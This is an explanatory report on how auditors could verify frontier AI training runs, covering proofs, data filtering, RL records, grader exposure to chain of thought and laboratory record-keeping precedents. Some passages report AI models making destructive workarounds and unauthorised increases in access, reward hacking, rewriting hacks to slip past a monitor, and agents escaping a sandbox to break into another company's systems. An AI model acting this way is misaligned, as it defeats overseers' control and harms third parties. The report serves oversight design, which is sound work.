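According to the June proposal, a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. The proposal covers only the pretraining of dense models in one data centre. Its 13 open problems include mixture-of-experts models, RL, training across several sites and traffic inside servers. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force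 them to redesign the protocol.

In their review, Xia and colleagues treat committing first and proving later as an open problem. They ask how far the overhead of continuous commitments can be reduced, what the developer should store and how much sampling an auditor needs. They also cite the June paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

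### Using sampled proofs on a finished run

Storage is a serious problem for an auditor who arrives months later. Under the proposal, the developer keeps the weights from each of the last 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes and cover about ten minutes of the example run. Keeping the weights from every step would take about 760,000 terabytes, so the developer would have to recreate the sampled steps from its checkpoints. If the 10,610 checks fell on random steps, they would land in nearly all of the run's 938 segments, and the developer would have to repeat most of the training. The developer would need much less computation if it divided the run into short windows and completed the proofs for each one before deleting its data. The reviewer would have to require this in the plan.

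Sampling can also miss small alterations. If the auditor thoroughly checked 1,000 random steps, a developer that had altered 1% of all steps would escape detection only about once in 23,000 tries. But if the developer had altered just one of the example's 940,000 steps, the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Hardware faults would also silently corrupt about 250 to 2,500 calculations during the example run, at the rates cited in the proposal, and nobody can yet reliably distinguish such errors from tampering.

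Some deviations would still be easy to catch. If a developer trains on *a* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the input have a

1 − a^(−Q)

chance of finding a step that used undeclared data. For deviation A, *a* is 1.2, so 17 checks give a 95% chance. If the developer took extra steps, the network taps would also count more exchanges between servers than the declared number of steps requires.

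Deviation D is harder for this design, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't finished the extension that would prove the starting weights came from a random seed. The auditor could regenerate the weights instead, but that would sacrifice some of the secrecy. The design doesn't cover deviations C and E, because both occur in RL.

The checking software needs an audit too, because a proof covers only what the software encodes. Xia and colleagues found that one version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs, still accepted a proof after they changed the model's weights. The code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

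The 598 random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching deviation B would cost about $7,200, at no more than $12 each. Like a replay, they would miss forbidden text that the developer added to the dataset before committing to it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on sampled text inside the proof, so that the developer could prove that the classifier flagged less than a set share of the sample. The auditor would then depend on the classifier to recognise forbidden text, because no one outside the company would have read it.

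## Auditing the training data

Replays and proofs can show that a run used the dataset whose digest the developer filed, but an auditor still has to examine the text to see whether it met the plan's conditions, such as containing no detailed protocols for growing dangerous pathogens. The auditor must also examine the same files the cluster read, because a developer could present a clean dataset and train on another. The auditor therefore checks each file's digest against the Merkle root in the plan before drawing samples.

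### From source to batch

The developer changes a document several times between collecting it and training on it, and each change gives the file a new digest. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) describe the same problem with photographs. Some cameras sign each picture, but a cropped picture no longer matches its signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust the software. They conclude that current pipelines can't fully verify the processing that turns raw data into a training set. An auditor can still repeat the processing if the developer keeps the right records.

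| Step | Record to keep | How the auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source manifest: origin, date and digest of each raw file | Fetch a sample again, or compare it with the supplier's copy |
| Licence check | Terms for each source and any exclusions | Ask the licensor |
| Filtering | Digest of the filter, its threshold, and document counts before and after | Run the filter again |
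| Deduplication | Method, settings and counts before and after | Run it again on the whole source, since copies may be in different files |
| Mixing | Each source's share and number of repetitions | Count the sources in sampled batches |
| Tokenisation | Digest of the tokeniser and token counts | Convert sampled files again and compare digests |

A filter's threshold matters as much as the filter itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of their training data. In the final phase of training, one classifier removed 4.96% of the documents at a strict threshold and 2.02% at a looser one. A developer may be tempted to loosen its filters, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, leaving low-quality text in the data worked better than filtering it out.

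Some filters work on individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a version that leaves unwanted tokens in the text but stops the model from learning to predict them. The training data file's digest is then the same with or without the filter, so the developer also has to submit a digest of the list of blocked tokens.

An outside data supplier would make the first two rows of the table easier to check. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would collect text from the internet, license it to developers and verify that they trained on nothing else. The paper also acknowledges that model-generated text could make such a trust less important.

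### Testing for forbidden content

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds no pathogen protocols. If 0.1% of documents were pathogen protocols, the chance of drawing none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. O'Brien and colleagues' main dataset averaged about 1,220 tokens per document. At that length, the example plan's 15 trillion tokens make up about 12.3 billion documents, so about 12 million could still be pathogen protocols. To lower that limit to 1,000 at the same confidence, the auditor would have to read about 37 million documents without finding one.

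Even a good filter can miss millions of forbidden documents. O'Brien and colleagues first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. In tests, this caught 98.2% of the unwanted documents, though more than half of what it flagged was harmless. If 1% of the example's documents were forbidden, a filter with the same catch rate would miss about 2.2 million. An auditor would need to read about 17,000 random documents from the filtered data for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

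A targeted search needs far less reading. Suppose the auditor runs a different classifier that recognises half of the missed documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 0.9% of the flagged documents would be real violations, so reading 340 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor shouldn't reuse the developer's classifier, because it has already removed most of what it can recognise.

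The auditor can also search for known texts. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their test documents, and found 156 documents with such matches. They caution that this method can miss shorter or heavily paraphrased passages.

To test the filter, the auditor adds known forbidden documents to a copy of the raw data and runs the filter version whose digest the developer filed. If the filter removes all 300 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of documents like them. The planted set should therefore be varied. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so they had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles. The set should also include short forbidden passages inside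 otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English text.

The auditor could re-run the filter on the entire dataset with relatively little compute. O'Brien and colleagues filtered 550 billion tokens in about a day and a half on 80 H100s. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the chip-hours in the example's pretraining. A full re-run would reveal a looser threshold or a skipped file, but it would repeat any mistakes the filter made the first time.

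### How much filtering changes a model

These checks are worth doing only if filtering affects what the model can do. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The test had two versions, and guessing would score 25% on either.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
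|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered by the list of terms | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Same, but with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The experiment covered one model size and used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering seems to work better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies such as toxic language.

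Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. They removed medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous text. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, training was about 30 times less efficient at teaching the model to predict medical text when they removed whole documents, and more than 7,000 times less efficient when they removed individual tokens.

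A small amount of text can undo some of this. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a filtered model with 1 billion parameters on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, because predicting the text of a paper is different from answering questions about dangerous biology. However, deviation B adds 750,000 times as many tokens, so an auditor can't dismiss it for being only 0.5% of the data. Tokens scattered through pretraining may have less effect than the same number added at the end, and neither experiment shows how a 400-billion-parameter model would respond.

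### Asking the model what it trained on

An auditor who suspects that the manifest is incomplete may find some evidence in the finished model. Like the memorisation tests used with replays, membership inference treats unusually good predictions of a text as a sign that the model trained on it. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so the strongest methods compare the model with reference models that were not trained on the text.

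Researchers often measure a membership inference attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random document from the training data higher than a random document from outside that data. Guessing gives 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models and still got an AUC below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, the AUC was 0.553.

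Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared documents written before and after the model's training cutoff. Their tests may have detected differences in the documents' dates or topics rather than whether the model had trained on them. To avoid this, Banaei and colleagues paired documents of similar origin, length and difficulty and randomly chose one from each pair to train on. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own run, on otherwise identical data, served as the reference.

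With this nearly ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767 for documents the model had seen once. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Groups of documents were much easier to identify. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting the training, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was the checkpoint from before the last stage of training. Repeated documents were also easier to identify. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, they identified 6% of scientific papers seen once and 79% of those seen eight times.

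An auditor of a frontier model would rarely have a good reference model, because training a second 400-billion-parameter model would cost about as much as training the first. An earlier checkpoint is a more realistic reference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal from each document gets weaker as developers train larger models on more data with fewer repetitions. The signal also fades during training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first sixth of their run had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that fine-tuning data is easier to detect.

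Auditors could also falsely accuse a developer. After the insertions, the OLMo model also became better at predicting scientific papers it had not trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. A developer that trained on approved virology reviews could therefore appear to have used forbidden virology papers, unless the auditor checked whether the model predicted those papers better than similar ones known to be outside the dataset.

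### Text written by other models

Synthetic text has no outside source to compare with, so the developer needs to record how it was generated. The record should include the digest of the model used, the prompts, the settings, the random seeds and the rule for rejecting outputs. The auditor can then regenerate a sample. Cankaya's experiments suggest that the regenerated text can match the original exactly if the developer also records the hardware and software.

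When a model wrote some of the training text, auditors need a record of how that model was trained. If it was trained on unfiltered data, its output could reintroduce information that the developer removed from the main dataset. A filter for known documents or terms may miss that information when it is reworded.

O'Brien and colleagues used a model to rewrite biological-threat papers with incorrect information, hoping that training on them would reduce their filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but the models' scores on the threat questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the text helped the models exploit patterns in the test without teaching them the facts. An auditor who saw a higher score would still have to find out whether the model had learned the facts or was only exploiting such patterns.

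Text collected from the web includes unlabelled writing by models, so a plan that bans all machine-written text would be nearly impossible to check. A ban on text that the developer generated with unlisted models or bought from them is more practical, because invoices and chip-hour records can provide evidence.

### Leaving the data where it is

A developer may refuse to send its dataset to an auditor because the selection of data is a trade secret, or because licences and privacy law forbid it. The auditor can instead send a program to the data. The program runs in a trusted execution environment with hardware attestation, where it checks each file against the filed Merkle root, searches it, and releases only the agreed results. The developer can inspect the program first to make sure it won't copy the data.

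Sometimes the auditor also has secrets, such as a list of dangerous sequences. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes work by the non-profit OpenMined on audits in which the developer doesn't reveal its model and the auditor doesn't reveal its tests. If the search terms are secret, the developer can't inspect the whole program, so both sides need to agree to strict limits on what the program can send out.

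Searching a dataset inside a trusted execution environment is less demanding than training a frontier model in one, because the filter can be a small model that reads one file at a time. But a count of flagged documents doesn't show whether those documents broke the rules, so someone still has to read a sample, perhaps in a supervised room at the developer's offices.

### Finding deviation B

Deviation B's 75 billion undeclared tokens would fill about 61 million documents. If the developer left these documents out of the manifest, the auditor won't find them by reading the declared files and has to rely on replay or storage logs. If the developer listed them under the name of an approved source, a random sample of 598 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

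The auditor might not recognise an unapproved document in the sample. A laboratory protocol would stand out in a source labelled as computer code, but a pirated novel would look normal among licensed novels. The auditor therefore has to trace the sampled documents to their origin, for example by asking the publisher which books it supplied. Some honest documents will be untraceable because web pages disappear. If 5% of documents are untraceable for this reason, ten times deviation B's share, finding a few doesn't show that the run deviated from its plan. The auditor should instead look for sources with an unusually high share of untraceable documents.

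Comparing document counts takes less work. Filtering and deduplication only remove documents, so if a source has more documents at tokenisation than at collection, text must have been added from somewhere else. A developer could hide this by inflating the count at collection, but that count would then not match the supplier's records. If the auditor already suspects that a particular library of pirated books was used, membership inference on a few hundred of them could add evidence, provided the auditor can find similar books that were not used in training.

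## Checking reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

RL is harder to audit than pretraining because the model writes most of its training data during training. In the example plan, it generates about 3.1 trillion tokens and learns from 625 billion of them. The reviewer can approve the tasks and graders in advance, but not the text the model will generate.

What the model learns also depends on things outside it. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools, may run code, look up stored web pages and send its work to another model for grading. Changing the software that runs the code, the stored pages or the grading model changes the training. RL is also rarely one continuous run. Engineers start many short runs from one checkpoint, drop most of them and sometimes merge the rest. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), early internal use of its model Claude Mythos Preview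 revealed problems such as destructive workarounds and unauthorised increases in access. The company then added several RL environments that penalise this behaviour. Under the example plan, adding them would have required an amendment.

Fine-tuning is easier to replay because its dataset is fixed. A regulator with 128 chips could repeat a billion-token fine-tuning of the example model in about 13 hours, so it could check the whole run instead of a sample. It is harder to show that the developer did no other fine-tuning. A job this small is barely visible in the chip-hour ledger but can still change what a model does.

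### The record of an RL run

To check an RL run, an auditor needs more than the checkpoints and data that suffice for pretraining.

| Item | What the developer saves | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Digest of the weights and optimiser state | Whether the run started where the plan said |
| Environment | Digests of its software, tasks and tools | Whether the reviewer approved it |
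| Rollout | Prompt, every token, every tool response, random seed, version of the weights | Whether the declared model wrote it |
| Grader | Digest of the code or model, and the exact input it received | Whether it saw only what the plan allowed |
| Score | The raw score and any later adjustment | Whether the grader gives the same score again |
| Selection | Which rollouts the developer kept, and the rule for keeping them | Whether the developer followed the rule |
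| Update | The rollouts used, their order, the settings and a digest of the new weights | Whether these inputs produce those weights |
| Outcome | Whether the developer continued, merged or discarded the run, and which tests it took | Whether the final model descends from declared runs |

At four bytes per token, the text of every rollout in the example, including the discarded ones, would take up only about 12.5 terabytes. If each update uses 16 million tokens, as in pretraining, the RL stage has about 39,000 updates, and saving the weights after every one would take about 31,000 terabytes. Saving the weights and optimiser state after every 100th update would take about 1,600 terabytes, and the developer could recreate the updates in between.

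The developer has to save the rollouts it discards because choosing what to discard is part of the training. Suppose half of the model's successful attempts at a task are honest and half exploit a flaw in the test. If the developer trained only on the attempts that exploit the flaw, it would teach the model to cheat, even if the record contained no false scores.

Discarded runs matter too, because if a developer makes ten short runs and keeps the one that does best on a safety test, the result is weaker evidence about how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to the same evaluations can raise a model's scores on them without improving its behaviour in comparable situations.

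Some of these records are becoming available to outsiders. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to records of interventions in training. The intervention records could serve much the same purpose as a plan's amendment log.

### Auditing one update

Suppose a rollout in the example averages 10,000 tokens and the model attempts each task eight times. One update then requires about 8,000 rollouts for 1,000 tasks, and the model learns from about 1,600 of them. The auditor picks an update at random, loads the weights from just before it, and checks the rollouts, the scores and the new weights.

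To write each token of a rollout, the software calculates the probability of every possible token and uses a random number to pick one. Suppose it picks "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.60000, the probability of "yes". If the random number is 0.59999 and a rounding difference lowers the probability to 0.59998 in the replay, the software picks another token, and the rest of the rollout may differ too. If this happened once in 100,000 tokens, about 90% of 10,000-token rollouts would match their records in full. If it happened once in 10,000 tokens, only 37% would.

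The auditor can prevent one mismatch from affecting later positions by feeding the recorded text to the model instead of generating it again. The model calculates the token probabilities at every position, and the auditor checks whether the recorded random numbers would have picked the recorded tokens. In an honest record, mismatches should be rare and occur only where the random number was very close to a boundary between two tokens. If a different model wrote the text or someone edited it, many mismatches would be far from a boundary.

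Even this check can fail if the developer doesn't record enough detail. Cankaya's exact replays required the same batch size, but in RL the batch can change constantly as some rollouts finish and others begin. Some systems also update the weights while rollouts are still in progress, so different parts of one rollout may come from different versions of the model.

Tool responses can also differ the second time, because a program may take longer or a web page may have changed. The auditor should give the model the recorded responses, then separately repeat a sample of the tool calls in the saved environment. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access should help, since a stored copy of a web page has a digest and doesn't change.

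The auditor next checks the score. If the grader is a program that tests the model's code, the auditor reruns it on the saved output. Tests with time limits can give different results on different machines, so a changed score isn't proof of tampering. If the grader is a model, the auditor can check its output the same way as the rollout. A human's score can't be recomputed, so the auditor needs a signed record of it.

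Finally, the auditor recomputes the update. One common method compares each score with the others for the same task:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here *rᵢ* is the score of rollout *i*, and *Aᵢ* determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout's tokens. If one rollout in eight scores 1 and the others score 0, *A* is 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. If a faulty grader also gives 1 to one of the failures, *A* becomes 1.73 for each of the two rollouts that scored 1 and −0.58 for each of the other six. One wrong score therefore changes the effect of all eight rollouts, and an auditor can't confirm the update without all of them.

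The rounding differences that complicate pretraining replays occur here too. Many methods also limit each update by comparing a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Developers often use different software to generate text and to train the model, and the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The record therefore has to include the values that the update used.

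With a complete record, the computation is practical. At 40% utilisation, 128 chips could check the text of all 8,000 rollouts in about 21 minutes and repeat the update in about 13. Running the environments and graders would take extra time.

### When graders see the model's reasoning

A plan can also restrict how the developer trains the model. For example, it could adopt OpenAI's rule against showing a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to automated graders.

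Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected environments involved office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

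*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two other incidents. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The scoring system for an older model, Opus 4, could also see the model's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

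OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning when it built a system to detect this automatically and ran it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had used the affected grader for 1.5% of the rollouts of one released model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

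Redwood Research suggests that someone who inspected the exact inputs to the grader for 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. The sampling formula gives these chances for the three incidents with published figures:

| Incident | Share exposed | Chance that 100 random inputs include one | Inputs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
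| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

For deviation E, it would be better to read at least one input for each version of each environment and grader, because an error in an environment's code can affect every rollout in that environment. A program could also search all the stored grader inputs for passages from the model's reasoning. This could find even a very rare error, but only if the developer saved the exact inputs.

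Redwood Research also proposes changing only the reasoning in a stored rollout and checking whether the score changes. This test can miss cases where the grader saw the reasoning. When OpenAI investigated its affected grader, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. If the grader is a model that the auditor can replay exactly, the auditor should instead compare the numbers the model computes internally for the original and changed rollouts, since these would differ even if the score didn't.

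Establishing that a grader saw the reasoning is much easier than determining what harm this did. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the effect was probably small, and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. But the comparison of scores couldn't rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of them. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, which is a guess, that could still have affected 1.5 billion tokens. An auditor can report deviation E without determining the harm, because the plan banned the input regardless of its effect.

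A developer could also follow the rule and still put pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the grader is allowed to see. Anthropic also used filters that could see the reasoning to select some fine-tuning data from earlier models' transcripts. To prevent this, the plan has to cover filters as well as graders.

The plan may also require monitoring, which an auditor can check by confirming that every rollout has a monitoring record. OpenAI requires automated monitoring of all RL training that uses tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute. In the example, this would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what deviation C uses, so the plan should list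 monitoring separately.

The auditor can test a monitor by planting examples of bad behaviour. In one test, a key part of Anthropic's RL monitoring detected about 90% of realistic reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task properly). Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable examples to make them less obvious. After up to 50 attempts at each, about 40% no longer counted as severe.

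### Keeping agents' transcripts

In RL, an agent that can run code might reach the computer that stores its transcripts and alter or delete the evidence of what it did. According to The Indian Express's report on OpenAI's guidelines, write-once storage makes it harder for agents to hide their actions and also prevents accidental edits. The software that writes the transcripts should save each action as it happens and run outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

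The software should number each rollout before it starts so that the auditor can spot missing transcripts. The auditor can also compare the number of stored tokens with the activity of the chips that generated them. Every rollout listed as an input to an update should have a transcript with a matching digest.

Developers can also use saved transcripts to test new safeguards on past incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The test is weaker evidence about new kinds of incident, because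 OpenAI already knew what had happened in this one.

### Proofs of fine-tuning and scores

Some researchers are trying to prove how parts of post-training were done without revealing the data or weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a model came from a public starting model, a committed dataset and a declared training procedure. The developer commits to the data, its sources and its licences, and the proof shows that the run selected each batch by the agreed rule. The system also counts how much data the run used from each source, which could enforce a plan's limits on each source's share.

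The system covers only methods that train a small number of weights, such as LoRA. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 16.8–31.2 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The system's approximations raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. The method would not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because it starts from a dataset fixed in advance.

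In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) study how to verify the scores given by reward models, which are graders trained to score answers. Proving that a model produced a score isn't sufficient if someone can attach the score to another answer or claim that it came from another model. In their tests, an ordinary proof stayed valid after six kinds of substitution like this. Their own system rejected all six because it ties the score to a particular request, set of weights and configuration.

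The tests covered reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on inputs of 128–1,024 tokens. Each proof took 49.8–206.1 seconds to produce and 1.94–5.11 seconds to check. At the slowest speed, proving 598 sampled scores would take about 34 hours. The example's rollouts are about ten times as long as the longest input tested, so their proofs would probably take much longer.

In 93.5–99% of cases, the converted models agreed with the originals on which of two answers was better. A developer would have to use the converted model during training, or the score in the proof might differ from the one used in training.

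Liao and colleagues' proof also begins after the software has turned the text into numbers, so it can't establish by itself which text the grader received. An auditor looking for deviation E would still have to check that the numbers came from the permitted input and didn't include the model's reasoning. The proof doesn't show that the declared model wrote the answer or that the developer used the score correctly in the update.

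### Tool results and human judgements

A proof of a whole RL step would face a more basic problem when a rollout depends on a website, a laboratory test or a person's opinion. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls such an outside source an oracle and proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every computation that uses one, even if the verifier is allowed to take much longer than the original computation.

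One example is a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every safety test. A business partner can't tell whether the results are genuine without testing the molecule, but submitting it for testing would reveal it. The theorem uses a mathematical version of this problem, with random bits in place of test results. It doesn't rule out private proofs for particular computations that are easier.

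Chiesa and colleagues also avoided the problem by having the oracle sign each question together with its answer. The company can then prove that it holds validly signed results without revealing them. This requires only a sound hash function and trust in the signer. In an RL run, the signer could be a laboratory, a human grader or trusted hardware that runs a tool.

The signer sees the question, so it may learn some of the developer's secrets. It must also keep its key private and sign only genuine answers. If the developer holds the key for its own tools, the developer can sign any answer. Even an honest signer can't stop a developer from asking the same question many times and reporting only the answer it prefers, so the signer should number the requests. Signatures would also be useful without zero-knowledge proofs, because an auditor replaying a rollout could trust the signed tool responses.

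### From the audited checkpoint to the released model

An audit applies to a particular set of weights, which the developer can change in minutes. Suppose it secretly trains a copy of an approved checkpoint to carry out cyber-attacks. It can then calculate how the secret training changed each weight and add those changes to the audited model:

W_released = W_audited + (W_secret − W_parent)

The final merge can transfer some of the new skill and takes less than 10¹² operations for the example model. That is too small to show up in any estimate of total compute, although the secret training would still have used chip time.

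The auditor should hash the weights that the developer deploys. If the hash differs from that of the last audited checkpoint, the developer must declare every operation in between, such as merging models or storing the weights at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. These operations are usually easy to repeat exactly. Any later training needs its own record, even if the developer keeps selling the model under the same name.

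Distillation is harder to trace because the new model inherits only text from its teacher, not weights. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from older ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research worries that training on flawed models' outputs will make their faults hard to remove from later models. Deviation E could therefore affect a model whose own graders never saw any reasoning.

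A full lineage must list every model that supplied weights, generated training data or graded rollouts, each with its digest and its own training record. The list can grow long because these models may have lineages of their own. The reviewer may have to accept some older models without complete records, but the plan should name those models.

### Finding deviation C

In deviation C, the undeclared cyber-attack environments use 5% of the RL compute. If they also account for 5% of the stored rollouts, and the developer labelled those rollouts as approved programming tasks, a random sample of 59 rollouts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would compare that rollout's prompt and tools with the approved environment's digest. Reading the text alone might not be enough, because legitimate security work can look similar.

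If the developer left those rollouts out of the record but used them in every update, replaying one update should reveal the omission. The undeclared share would be ten times as large as in deviation B. With exact replay, omitting even one rollout that contributed to the update would change the digest. It is less clear whether replay with a tolerance would work, since Choi and colleagues tested their version only on pretraining small models.

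The developer could instead put all the undeclared training between two declared updates. About 2,000 hidden updates would then leave only one gap, which random replays would almost certainly miss. The test for weight changes between checkpoints would be more useful, because 2,000 extra updates would probably change the weights by an unusually large amount.

If the developer trained a separate copy and merged it into the released model, the digests would not match. If the developer instead used the copy to write fine-tuning data for the released model, the released model's training record could still replay perfectly. The auditor would then have to ask for the copy's training record and, if the developer couldn't produce one, search the chip logs for the secret run.

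## What laboratory and clinical-trial audits show about record keeping

US regulators have audited the records of private laboratories since the 1970s. Like the auditor of a training run, an inspector usually arrives after the work is over and has to rely on the laboratory's records. Nobody can repeat a two-year study on the same rats, so the rules focus on how people make, change and keep records.

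### How fraud at one laboratory led to the rules

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the US. Chemical companies paid it to test their products on animals and sent the results to the government as evidence of safety. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35–40% of all such tests in private laboratories. It draws on internal documents from lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer. Rosner and Markowitz disclose that they have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto.

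In one set of studies, IBT fed rats PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, for two years. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, plotted the body weights he could find but had gaps where nobody had weighed the animals. He later testified that he watched his superior, Paul Wright, make up numbers to fill them. Staff also replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. In 1975, a draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write instead that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT's president agreed.

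The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976 and began examining others. In 1981, a grand jury indicted Wright and three colleagues over a study of an antibacterial ingredient in soap. The indictment alleged that they had under-reported animal deaths and passed off shorter exposures as a full 24 months. A federal court convicted three of the four in 1983.

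The FDA had issued its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in December 1978. The agency says it did so because its inspections during the 1970s had found poor practice in some of the studies behind regulated products, not just IBT's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed similar rules after learning of the IBT allegations. It had already approved some pesticides using IBT's data, and many of those products needed lengthy retesting, according to EPA (1983).

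Someone who read only IBT's final reports would have seen a complete set of body weights. A developer could fill a gap in its training logs with equally plausible loss values. An auditor can catch either kind of fabrication only by asking for the original record behind the reported number.

### The parts of Good Laboratory Practice

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (21 CFR Part 58, 1978) covers safety studies that companies submit to support an application. It doesn't cover early experiments to find out whether a substance is useful.

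Each study needs a written plan, called a protocol. It lists the objectives and methods, the animals, the doses, the measurements and their frequency, the statistical methods, and the records the laboratory will keep. The sponsor, usually the company that pays for the study, approves the protocol. Any later change needs a written reason and a dated signature, and the laboratory keeps these with the protocol.

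One scientist, the study director, has overall responsibility for the study and is the "single point of study control" under the rules. The director signs the protocol and any changes to it. If something unforeseen might affect the data, the director must make sure that staff record it and correct the problem.

A quality assurance unit checks the work. Its members may belong to the same company, but they must be entirely separate from the people who direct and carry out that particular study. They have five main tasks:

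1. They keep a master schedule of every study in the laboratory, with its start date, status and director.
2. They inspect each study while it is under way and report serious problems to management immediately.
3. They determine whether anyone departed from the protocol without authorisation.
4. They compare the final report with the raw data.
5. They sign a statement, which goes into the final report, giving the dates of their inspections and of their reports to management.

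Raw data means the original worksheets, notes and instrument records needed to reconstruct the study. Staff must record observations promptly, in ink if by hand, and sign and date each entry. A correction must leave the original entry visible and give a reason. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory keeps a sample of each batch of the test substance for later analysis.

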